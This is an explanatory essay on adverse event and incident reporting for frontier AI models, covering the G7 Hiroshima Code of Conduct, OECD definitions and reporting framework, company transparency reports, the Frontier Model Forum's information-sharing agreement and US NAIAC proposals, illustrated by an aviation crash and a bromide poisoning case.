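# Adverse event reporting for frontier AI models and the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

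## What adverse event reporting is and why frontier models raise the need

Adverse event reporting is the practice of telling a designated body when something harmful or unwanted follows the use of a product. Drug makers, airlines and car manufacturers have done it for decades, often because the law requires it. The practice is still new in artificial intelligence (AI). The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, addressed incidents in its voluntary Hiroshima Code of Conduct of October 2023, and the European Union and California have since written reporting duties into law.

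### From the event to the file

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop in Virginia. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that the pilots discovered the close call only after landing and reported it to United, which sent a cautionary notice to all its pilots. About six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place, descended to 1,800 feet and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

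United's warning had never reached TWA. No system existed for passing such details to other carriers' pilots, according to *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At the public hearing, witnesses from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA* quotes the accident investigators, who rejected that account because various organisations had seen the problem for several years. The crash led to a national reporting programme, run by NASA, that takes voluntary, confidential reports from the whole industry.

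A report can prevent the next accident only if somebody recognises the event and reports it, an organisation records it, and the record reaches people who can act on it. In 1974 all of this worked inside United, but the record did not reach anyone outside the company.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2025, shows how far the same steps can be followed with an AI model. It describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and read that bromide can replace chloride. For three months he used sodium bromide instead of table salt. He then came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital, part of it under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre,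 compared with a normal upper limit of 7.3.

The man at first said that he took no medicines or supplements, and the doctors identified bromide poisoning from odd laboratory values and a call to Poison Control. He mentioned the chatbot only as he improved. The doctors wrote the case up for a medical journal, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection, filed the article under Incident 1166. No public authority for AI appears in the account. When a reporter from Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which the service is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

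The doctors had no access to the conversation, so they could only infer from the dates that the man had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they wrote that they would never know with certainty what he had read. When they put a similar question to version 3.5 themselves, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

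### Adverse event, hazard, near miss and incident

An adverse event is recorded whether or not anyone has proved that the product caused it. Investigators work out the cause later, from many reports and other evidence. In January 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of liver injury in patients taking the heart drug dronedarone. Two of the patients, both women of about 70, had needed liver transplants, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Dronedarone (Multaq®) and Liver Injury* (2011). Two cases were not enough to establish whether the drug was responsible, but the FDA had the potential risk added to the drug's label and said in *Severe liver injury associated with the use of dronedarone* that it was still reviewing reports.

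The vocabulary for AI comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, split events by whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which at least one AI system, through its development, its use or a malfunction, causes harm directly or indirectly. The harm must be of one of these kinds:

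- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. A serious incident involves a more severe form of the same harms, such as a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster, which the OECD ranks above a serious incident, disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

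The bromide case can illustrate all the terms, with two invented variations for the near miss and the milder incident.

| Term | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | Something harmful or unwanted follows use; the cause may be open | A man falls ill after acting on a chatbot's answer that nobody can recover |
| AI hazard | Harm could plausibly follow | The chatbot offers bromide as a substitute for chloride without a health warning |
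| Near miss | An event could have caused harm and did not | A user orders sodium bromide, reads the packet and throws it away |
| AI incident | Actual harm follows from the system | A user takes bromide for some weeks and suffers fatigue and insomnia |
| Serious incident | The harm is grave | A user spends three weeks in hospital with psychosis |

The OECD's definition of an incident is broad. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health and a company's financial loss as harm to property. They include deliberate misuse, accidents that arise when several AI systems interact, and harm done before release, such as breaching copyright by training a model on protected material. The basic definition has no severity threshold. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious and which incidents and hazards it wants reported, and they add that many small incidents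 may together amount to a serious one.

It is also narrower than "adverse event" because it requires a causal link. A hospital that reports that a patient fell ill after using a chatbot usually cannot certify that the chatbot led to the illness. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) softens this requirement in its template for an incident file, which has a field for how the system relates to the event, with options ranging from direct cause and contributing factor to overreliance and human error. Anyone may submit a report, including the person harmed, and the severity field accepts hazards as well as incidents. Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory, and these do not include the system's name and version or the organisation behind it. Leaving those fields optional suits doctors who can only guess at the version, but it would hinder an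 authority that wanted to find every report about one model.

Usage elsewhere is looser. The AI Incident Database, for one, indexes near harms alongside harms.

### Frontier models, developers and deployers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds a second criterion, that the model could pose severe risks to public safety. Lawmakers have preferred a threshold they can measure. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

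The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it in a product or service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but often they are different companies. For example, the language-learning company Duolingo built its service Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third party may also host the model, which means running it on its servers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts.

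The division matters for reporting because each party sees different information. The deployer receives data on how people use its product. The host also receives and processes that data, but users and deployers often expect it not to look. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it), others can run the model on their own machines, and the developer may learn nothing about what happens there.

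### Four practices that are easily confused with it

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a transparency report, often called a system card or model card, on the model's training, abilities and known limits. Kolt and colleagues list such documents separately from safety incidents and near misses in their scheme of what developers could disclose. The company chooses when to write the card and decides much of what goes in it, while an event triggers an incident report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between event-triggered reports and the quarterly filings of listed companies, in which a firm assesses its own risks. They argue that a report triggered by an event leaves the firm less discretion.

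Vulnerability disclosure starts with a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. In coordinated disclosure, which is common in cybersecurity, the finder, the vendor and sometimes a government body work together to repair the flaw before making it public. Some overlap with adverse event reporting is unavoidable, because a flaw that could plausibly lead to harm fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, and a system that accepts hazard reports will receive some vulnerabilities. Secrecy until the repair is ready helps with vulnerabilities, but it would defeat much of the purpose of adverse event reporting, as the TWA crash shows.

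A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing, often against the employer's wishes, and so needs legal protection from retaliation. An adverse event report need not accuse anyone. The United crew reported its own mistake to its own company, and a manufacturer that reports a drug reaction may have broken no rule. If a company conceals an event it should report, an employee who tells the authority is both blowing the whistle and reporting an adverse event.

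Pre-release testing is meant to predict harm. Testers give a model questions and tasks before its public release, and in red-teaming they act as attackers. A bad test result describes what the model did under the tester's conditions, whereas an incident report records what happened to somebody. The one exception is a test that harms an outside party, which is itself an incident because the OECD's definition covers a system's development as well as its use.

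### The argument for reporting after release

Gailmard and colleagues, four researchers at Stanford University, make the fullest case for bringing adverse event reporting to frontier models. They first argue that many harms depend on context. A general-purpose model is used in hospitals, courts and customer service, and downstream companies retrain it on their own data, which can weaken its safety features without their noticing. The bromide answer is a small example. The danger came from how the man used what he had read about swapping chloride for bromide, which the doctors supposed was meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

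Testing before release therefore cannot find every harm. The paper's title refers to two kinds of ignorance. The first is what regulators know they do not know, such as how a given model will behave in a sensitive setting. The second covers abilities and uses that no one has thought of yet, so no one can write a test for them. Stein and colleagues also conclude that testing will miss some harms, because connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in ways that are hard to predict. Neither paper argues that testing is useless or estimates the share of harms it misses. A tester who had thought to ask about chloride would have had the bromide answer within minutes, as the doctors did. But testers do not know all the questions to ask, and reports from the field are one way to find more of them.

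The remaining premise is that developers hold the information. Regulators have few experts of their own and can see little of proprietary systems, and companies invoke trade secrecy. Gailmard and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who publicly warned of biosecurity risks while the supporting evidence from internal studies stayed unpublished. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by three of the same researchers, cites social media as a precedent. Governments never required platforms to monitor and report harms systematically, so they had little information until crises forced them to react.

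This premise needs qualifying, because the people who know about a harm are often not the people who know what caused it. In the bromide case, the hospital knew about the harm but did not have the conversation. Even if OpenAI had a record of the chat about chloride, the company could not have learned from that record that the man later developed psychosis. When people run models on their own machines, there may be no company with any records. A reporting duty on developers alone would therefore miss many adverse events. Gailmard and colleagues account for this by designing a system that also takes reports from deployers and users.

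If the premises hold, a central body that collects reports of actual events would learn things that neither tests nor company disclosures reveal. It would also be cheaper than licensing and auditing, which need a large expert staff from the start. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of 10 million dollars in 2024. A reporting system costs less because it is what Gailmard and colleagues call passive monitoring, in which the agency waits for reports to arrive. It therefore depends on people who can recognise an event and are willing to report it. The reports alone also cannot show how common a harm is, since that requires figures on how much people use the model.

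The argument is a reason for someone to collect the information, but a voluntary channel might be enough. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the enforcement of reporting as a separate design choice from the system's policy goal and the types of incident it covers. Of the eleven systems in other fields that Gailmard and colleagues compare, five are voluntary (though one of these has some emergency mandates), three are mandatory, and three combine the two. One of the voluntary systems is the aviation system that grew out of the TWA crash, which attracts reports by shielding people who file them from certain penalties, including the suspension of a pilot's certificate.

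The argument for mandatory reporting assumes not only that reports are useful but also that companies will keep quiet about events that could bring lawsuits, closer scrutiny or bad press. Gailmard and colleagues think this likely and note that voluntary systems suffer from missing and incomplete reports even where the law protects reporters. They worry as much that a broad or vague duty would invite superficial compliance and bury the agency in trivial reports. They propose requiring the main developers to report a short list of severe, clearly defined events, with a voluntary channel for the rest. The agency would revise this arrangement as it learned. The evidence for the proposal comes from medicine, transport and cybersecurity, so how candid AI developers would be without a duty remains a matter of judgement.

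## What the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct asks about incidents

In May 2023, the leaders of the G7 met in Hiroshima and launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a series of talks on how to govern advanced AI. The talks produced the Code of Conduct on 30 October. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Code alongside a set of guiding principles that the G7 addressed to everyone who develops or uses AI. The Code is more detailed and offers voluntary guidance to developers.

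The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct lists eleven actions, ranging from testing models before release to watermarking their output. Two of them concern incidents. Action 2 covers how a developer handles incidents after release, and Action 4 covers what it tells others about them.

### Action 2: monitoring, records and channels

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers, in the heading of Action 2, to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment "and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse". Developers should therefore deal with vulnerabilities in every case but with incidents only where appropriate, and the G7 did not explain when dealing with incidents would be inappropriate. One possible reason for the qualifier is that a developer that has published its model's weights may be unable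 to act on what others do with them.

The text under the heading covers monitoring, record-keeping and channels for outsiders, and the wording gets weaker from one to the next. Developers "should" monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and take appropriate action, "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk". This qualifier lets a university group with a small research model do less than a company with millions of users, which is sensible in a code that both may endorse. It also leaves each organisation to judge its own level of risk.

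Under the Code, organisations are "encouraged to maintain appropriate documentation of reported incidents". Because this is only encouraged, an organisation that keeps no such records has not departed from the Code. Read literally, "reported" covers only incidents that somebody has brought to the developer, not those its own staff find in the logs.

The wording is weakest on reports from outsiders, where organisations are only "encouraged to consider" steps such as helping users and others outside the organisation find and report "issues and vulnerabilities". A company that considers a reporting form for users and decides against it has still followed this provision. The examples given are bounties, contests and prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses. A final sentence adds that channels should be open to a diverse set of stakeholders "where appropriate", but it covers only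 channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

These vulnerability disclosure tools suit a security researcher who has found a way around a model's safeguards. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had a patient with odd laboratory values, but no model flaw to report. The word "issues" could be read to cover their case, but a developer could follow Action 2 closely and still have no reporting channel that a hospital would think to use.

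### Action 4: telling others

Action 4 is the part of the Code closest to adverse event reporting. Under its heading, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among themselves, "including with industry, governments, civil society, and academia". A developer can work towards reporting for years without filing a report, for example by joining talks about a future system. The heading also puts sharing among developers first and lists governments as one of several other parties, so it is less definite about reporting incidents to governments than about sharing them with other developers.

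The word "incidents" does not appear again after the heading. The text beneath lists the information that developers should share:

- evaluation reports;
- information on security and safety risks;
- dangerous capabilities, intended or unintended;
- attempts to get around safeguards.

The list in Action 4 is open-ended, so it still includes incidents because the heading does. But Action 4 gives developers no guidance on what to put in a report after an accident.

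The code says organisations should work together to report "relevant information" to the public, and should also share it "with relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The developer decides what is relevant, which authority is relevant and whether sharing with it is appropriate. Such reporting must also safeguard intellectual property rights, a requirement set out in the only sentence under the heading that uses neither "relevant" nor "appropriate".

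Suppose OpenAI had learned of the bromide case the day the man entered hospital. Under Action 2, it should have taken appropriate action, perhaps by changing how the model answers questions about replacing chloride, and the G7 would have encouraged it to keep a record. Under Action 4, it could have told other developers, a health agency, the public or nobody, and defended any of these choices as appropriate.

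### The Code measured against a reporting duty

An effective reporting requirement must specify which events trigger it, who must report, to whom, by when, with what information, and what happens to those who do not comply.

| What a duty needs | What the Code provides |
|---|---|
| A defined event | The word "incidents", without a definition or a threshold of severity |
| A reporter | Organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", without a measure of which systems these are |
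| A recipient | Other developers, governments, civil society, academia and the public, but no named office |
| A deadline | None |
| Required contents | Examples of information worth sharing, none of them specific to an incident |
| A sanction | None, since the Code is voluntary |

The Code comes closest to being complete in specifying who should report. Everyone agrees that OpenAI and Google develop some of the most advanced systems, though it is unclear which other developers do. The G7 could not use the OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard to specify which events to report, because Perset and Aranda published them only in 2024.

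The Code's most damaging omission is probably that it doesn't say who should receive incident reports. If one developer informs a ministry about an incident, another writes a blog post and a third mentions it to a competitor, all three have shared information, but nobody has all three accounts. Nobody can then notice that they describe the same fault, or that a fourth developer has stayed silent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also lists the anonymity of reporters and the steps taken after a report among its seven design dimensions, and the Code has no provision on either.

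The Code's preamble offers a good defence of all this. The G7 called on organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and left each jurisdiction free to implement them in its own way. On this reading, the table compares the Code with something it was never meant to be. Seven governments with different legal systems agreed on a text within about five months of the summit, which gave companies something to follow in the meantime. The EU and California then wrote binding rules.

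The defence that the Code is voluntary explains its lack of a sanction well, since only a legislature could have created an enforceable one. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a definition and a designated recipient for reports, because a voluntary system can still be precise. NASA's aviation reporting system is also voluntary, and pilots who use it know where to send a report and what protection to expect in return. The G7 could have provided a reporting address and a form without requiring anyone to use them.

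The G7 also called the Code a living document that it would review and update. The copy in *Documents of Achievement*, a collection from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that runs up to Canada's 2025 presidency, still has the original text under both actions. Outsiders have suggested changes. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, an academic article, proposes a common vocabulary for AI governance and specific ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. A common vocabulary could include the definition of an incident that the Code lacks, and a route to redress would give injured people a reason to report harm.

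### The OECD reporting framework

In the Code, the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools to help organisations "stay accountable". It repeated the commitment in a declaration at Trento in March 2024 and gave the work to the OECD, which produced a questionnaire known as the reporting framework. Organisations use the questionnaire to describe their general practices, not to report individual events. The OECD's 29-field template for describing a single incident is a separate project by Perset and colleagues.

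The OECD tried out a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. The final version opened on 7 February 2025, the date given in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It has 39 questions in seven sections:

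1. risk identification and evaluation;
2. risk management and information security;
3. transparency reporting;
4. organisational governance, incident management and transparency;
5. ways to authenticate AI-generated content;
6. research on safety and societal risks;
7. wider human and global interests.

The OECD estimated that answering would take three to four hours and told organisations to leave out confidential or proprietary data.

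Eight of the 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mention incidents. One is a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks. Others cover whether outsiders can report incidents and vulnerabilities, how the organisation addresses incidents, whether it documents the steps it takes, and whether it shares or publishes information about incidents. None of the questions requires the organisation to state how many incidents it had in the past year or to describe any of them, so it can answer all eight in full without disclosing that an incident has ever occurred.

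### What OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed reports on 15 April 2025 and answered yes to the question about using incident reports. They took different approaches to the other questions.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists several ways for outsiders to report problems: a vulnerability disclosure policy, a bug bounty programme, and a form for users whose model behaves in unexpected or unwanted ways. The form comes closest to an adverse event reporting channel, because users can fill it in without a technical finding. Staff enter identified risks in a register, assign each to an owner and track it until it is resolved. For "significant reported incidents", they keep investigation logs, look for the root cause, record corrective actions and share lessons with the relevant teams. They keep these records partly as evidence for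 security audits.

OpenAI was much less specific about what it discloses outside the company. It shares information about incidents directly with customers, partners or researchers "when appropriate", and makes regulatory or legal disclosures "where required". It publishes posts about incidents with a broader impact, such as major system updates or safety concerns, and elsewhere in the report calls these posts occasional. It weighs each disclosure against its security and confidentiality obligations. It did not explain what makes an incident significant or how severe one must be before the company tells an authority.

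Child sexual abuse material is an exception. OpenAI reports confirmed cases to the authorities and gives the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as an example. The company knows what counts as a case and where to report it, but the Code specifies neither for AI incidents.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), six of the eight answers on incidents only refer readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a part of its website. One of the other two is the yes about using incident reports. The last, on sharing information about incidents, adds that the company has signed an information-sharing agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, on the website, describes several ways for third parties to report security vulnerabilities and other safety issues, including a public disclosure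 policy with a form for security flaws.

According to these answers, both companies have some way of receiving reports, and OpenAI investigates significant incidents and keeps a record of them. The answers do not include how many incidents either company recorded, what they were, or whether any public authority heard about them. Neither company withheld anything the OECD had specifically requested.

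### How outsiders judged the reports

Bogen and colleagues, mainly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two US research organisations, reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed the AI community (110 responses), and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Many questions were about whether an organisation does a certain thing, which invites a yes and a general description. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or testing, and few gave figures.

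The largest developers were not necessarily the most forthcoming. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could, and rely on policy documents already published on their own terms. They counted 10 pages in Anthropic's report, 23 in Amazon's, 28 in Google's, 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's. A short report with many links may lead to as much information as a long one, but a company can change or delete the linked pages, making it difficult to establish later what it had claimed at the time.

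The OECD, which runs the framework, was more positive. Its September 2025 analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers incident management as part of a broad survey of practices. In the summary, OECD (2025) highlighted increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risk, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how models behave. In a separate post, the OECD saw a "cultural shift" towards voluntary transparency. The two assessments are compatible, because companies can become more willing to describe their practices without becoming easier to check. The OECD states that it does not review or verify submissions, and that participation does not certify compliance with the Code.

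For incident reporting, the critical reading is more convincing. A general description may well help a customer who wants to know whether a supplier has a safety team, but it is of little use to someone trying to find out whether two companies' models have failed in the same way. Bogen and colleagues suggest follow-up questions on matters such as escalation paths and board oversight, but even among these, none are about the incidents themselves.

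Companies have reasons to keep the reporting loose. Business at OECD, which represents employers and industry, welcomed the framework as a common format for sharing what firms do "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the participants met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Closer comparison would reward companies with good practices but expose gaps in the others, and any company that disliked this could stop taking part.

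The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rates companies and examined what they had published about reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. It recorded "No information found" for a serious incident reporting framework at Anthropic. This finding covers only public documents, so it does not show that Anthropic had no internal procedure. It suggests that someone looking for such a procedure seven months after Anthropic answered the OECD's questions could not find one. The institute also describes the stricter terms of the EU Code of Practice, which require companies to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

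### Version 2.0 and who has answered

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It gives model developers, application developers and deployers the questions most relevant to their role. It also takes account of AI agents, and its simpler, more structured form should suit small companies. OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it. Separating the roles addresses a criticism by Bogen and colleagues, who had found companies unsure whether to answer as developers or as deployers. The subject of the questionnaire has not changed. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes structured questions on practices and policies in areas that include incident reporting.

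By late November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The 2026 group includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, and probably Google, since one American entry has no name. Ten of the 35 organisations are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had filed in 2025, and France held the G7 presidency when the new version came out.

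Several important developers are missing. Meta and xAI do not appear for either year. The French developer Mistral AI pledged a report in May 2026 but had none in the list by November. Amazon had also pledged one, but its only report was still the one from 2025. Even among the 17 organisations that Bogen and colleagues counted in the task force that advised on the framework's development, fewer than half had submitted a report in the first round.

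The OECD's next analysis will include submissions that arrived by 1 September 2026. It will cover many more companies that use AI without training it. These deployers are often the first to hear from harmed customers, and they could describe how such complaints reach them and whether they pass them on to the developer. The analysis can draw general lessons only if their answers are specific enough.

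### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In Action 4, the G7 also asked developers to "establish or join mechanisms" for developing shared standards, tools and best practices. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic mentioned in its answers, is the main such mechanism that frontier developers have built themselves. It is an industry-supported non-profit whose remit since its launch in July 2023 has included setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information. In June 2026, its executive director told a subcommittee of the US Congress that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

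All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the previous year with the firms' experts and lawyers, working out what they could share voluntarily. The agreement covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and later updates set out:

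- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data used for training.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Firms may share information about who is behind an attack and how it works.
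- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of these kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The claim is plausible because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so each member gains from an early warning and gives away little in return. But the account comes from the body that runs the exchange, and outsiders have no independent record to check it against.

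The agreement fixes part of what failed in 1974. If Anthropic discovers a new way to manipulate its models, it now has an established channel for warning OpenAI, the kind United could have used to warn TWA. But only six companies are members, and xAI and Mistral AI are not among them. The agreement's categories are also limited to flaws, attackers and dangerous abilities, so harm to a user does not in itself fall into any of them. The bromide case involved no attack and no unusual capability, so a company could follow the agreement faithfully without telling anyone about that case.

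An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and from incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it. Slides that the Forum presented in May 2026 describe incident reporting as a notice that typically goes one way, from industry to an authority, within a defined period after the event. By that definition, the March 2025 agreement is not incident reporting, and the Forum does not claim otherwise.

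The distinction also shows a weakness in Action 4, where the G7 put "information sharing and reporting of incidents" in a single phrase. Companies that exchange jailbreaks can reasonably claim to be working towards this, even if they never report an accident to any authority. The Frontier Model Forum warns that confusing the two can produce mechanisms too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

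The Forum's account of information sharing also includes governments. A developer may choose to brief an agency on a new capability, an emerging threat or early findings from red-teaming. The two sides agree on what is useful to share, but the developer decides when to hold a briefing and on what subject. The Forum wants clearer legal frameworks and protections so that companies will do this more readily. Such briefings could alert officials to a danger earlier than any incident report, because they can take place before anyone has been harmed.

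## What the US National AI Advisory Committee recommended and what followed

Within weeks of the G7 publishing its Code, the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, recommended a trial of adverse event reporting for AI. Congress has not set one up, but California has passed a narrower version of the idea into law. In 2026, a series of AI incidents prompted competing federal proposals from Congress, the White House and Anthropic.

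### What NAIAC is

Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) through a defence law, and the committee first met in May 2022. It advises the President and the White House's National AI Initiative Office on subjects ranging from the economy to civil liberties. The administration does not have to follow the recommendations it publishes.

NAIAC (2025) lists executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM among its members, alongside academics, heads of non-profits and the director of a trade union institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also a member, so the companies that would have to file reports were represented on the committee that proposed them. Another member, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, later co-wrote the paper by Gailmard and colleagues that makes the fullest case for adverse event reporting.

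### The November 2023 recommendation

NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) summarises the recommendation, titled *Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting*. The United States needs a complete and accurate assessment of AI risks, but nobody understands the emerging risks of advanced models well, which makes it hard to write rules against them. NAIAC therefore recommended that the federal government "pilot an adverse event reporting system for AI". Developers, deployers and users could use it to report harmful events that stem from AI systems after deployment.

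The committee's recommendation goes further than the G7 Code. The government would run a reporting system, whereas the G7 left developers to choose whom to tell. Users could also report directly, without waiting for a developer to offer them a form. The man with bromide poisoning could have filed a report himself, but on a strict reading his doctors could not, since they were treating a user and had neither built nor deployed the chatbot.

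The summary's wording sets other limits. An event has to be harmful, which excludes near misses, and it has to occur after deployment, which excludes accidents during testing. It must also stem from the AI system, although in other fields people report adverse events before anyone has established the cause. Officials running a pilot could have relaxed any of these conditions after seeing which reports came in.

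In the summary, NAIAC did not name an agency to run the pilot or specify whether reporting would be voluntary or mandatory. It wrote that the system would "allow" people to report, which fits voluntary reporting better than mandatory reporting. Gailmard and colleagues later proposed mandatory reporting for a short list of severe events, but their proposal, published in 2025, was separate from NAIAC's.

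### The rapid response team proposed a month earlier

In October 2023, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* had proposed a different institution that would also track incidents. The AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT) would be sponsored by several agencies and led by the Department of Commerce. It would catalogue incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend solutions. It would also keep a current list of alerts, events and risks, such as circulating deepfake videos, systems that accidentally leak user information, and the use of AI in crime.

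NAIAC modelled ALRT on the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up in the 1980s to deal with threats to the early internet. DARPA placed CERT in an existing research centre, the Software Engineering Institute, and had a basic service running within several months. NAIAC wanted to repeat this by housing ALRT in a research centre that the government funds but does not run. Such a centre can handle company secrets and classified work, which matters if an incident involves, for example, help with a biological weapon.

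The two proposals complement each other. In October NAIAC described who would handle incidents and what they would do with them, but not how they would learn of them. It wrote only that the new structure would connect vendors, deployers and users, with "the right mix of voluntary commitments and incentives". In November it described who would report incidents. With those reports, the team proposed in October would not have to depend on the news and on whatever companies chose to disclose, and it would investigate reports that nobody else had the job of investigating.

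NAIAC returned to the subject briefly in December. Its *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) suggests that a new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explore a "safe harbor" for sharing information on matters that include adverse events. A safe harbour protects those who share information from some of the legal consequences. This could have given the reporting system an institution to host it and companies a reason to use it, but it was one suggestion in a list of possible projects.

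The government did create the institute. Of the ten recommendations NAIAC listed for its second year, it marked only this one as implemented by the White House. NAIAC later drafted advice for the incoming Trump administration, and Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) puts competitiveness and innovation first among the draft's cross-cutting priorities. Most of the original members' terms ended in April 2025.

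### Voluntary hubs and a national database

The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, introduced in the House in 2024, was the first bill in Congress devoted to AI incident reporting. It would have directed NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to its national vulnerability database and study the need for voluntary reporting of AI incidents, but it would not have required companies to report anything. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

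Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wanted to skip the study and set up a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably run by NIST. Their opening example is a laboratory that finds a dangerous new capability in its own model and must decide whether to disclose it publicly, tell the government in confidence or quietly fix it before release. Their hub would therefore accept warnings about models before they are deployed, which NAIAC's pilot would not. It would also give whistleblowers a place to report.

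In *Full Funding for NIST and AI Incident Reporting*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to mandate a hub of the same kind. The government would have had to build the hub, but companies could still have chosen whether to use it. In a companion memo, the group asked for the full $47.7 million that NIST had requested for its AI work in fiscal year 2025 and complained that the agency was chronically underfunded. Underfunding is an obstacle to having NIST receive the reports, because even a voluntary hub needs staff to read them.

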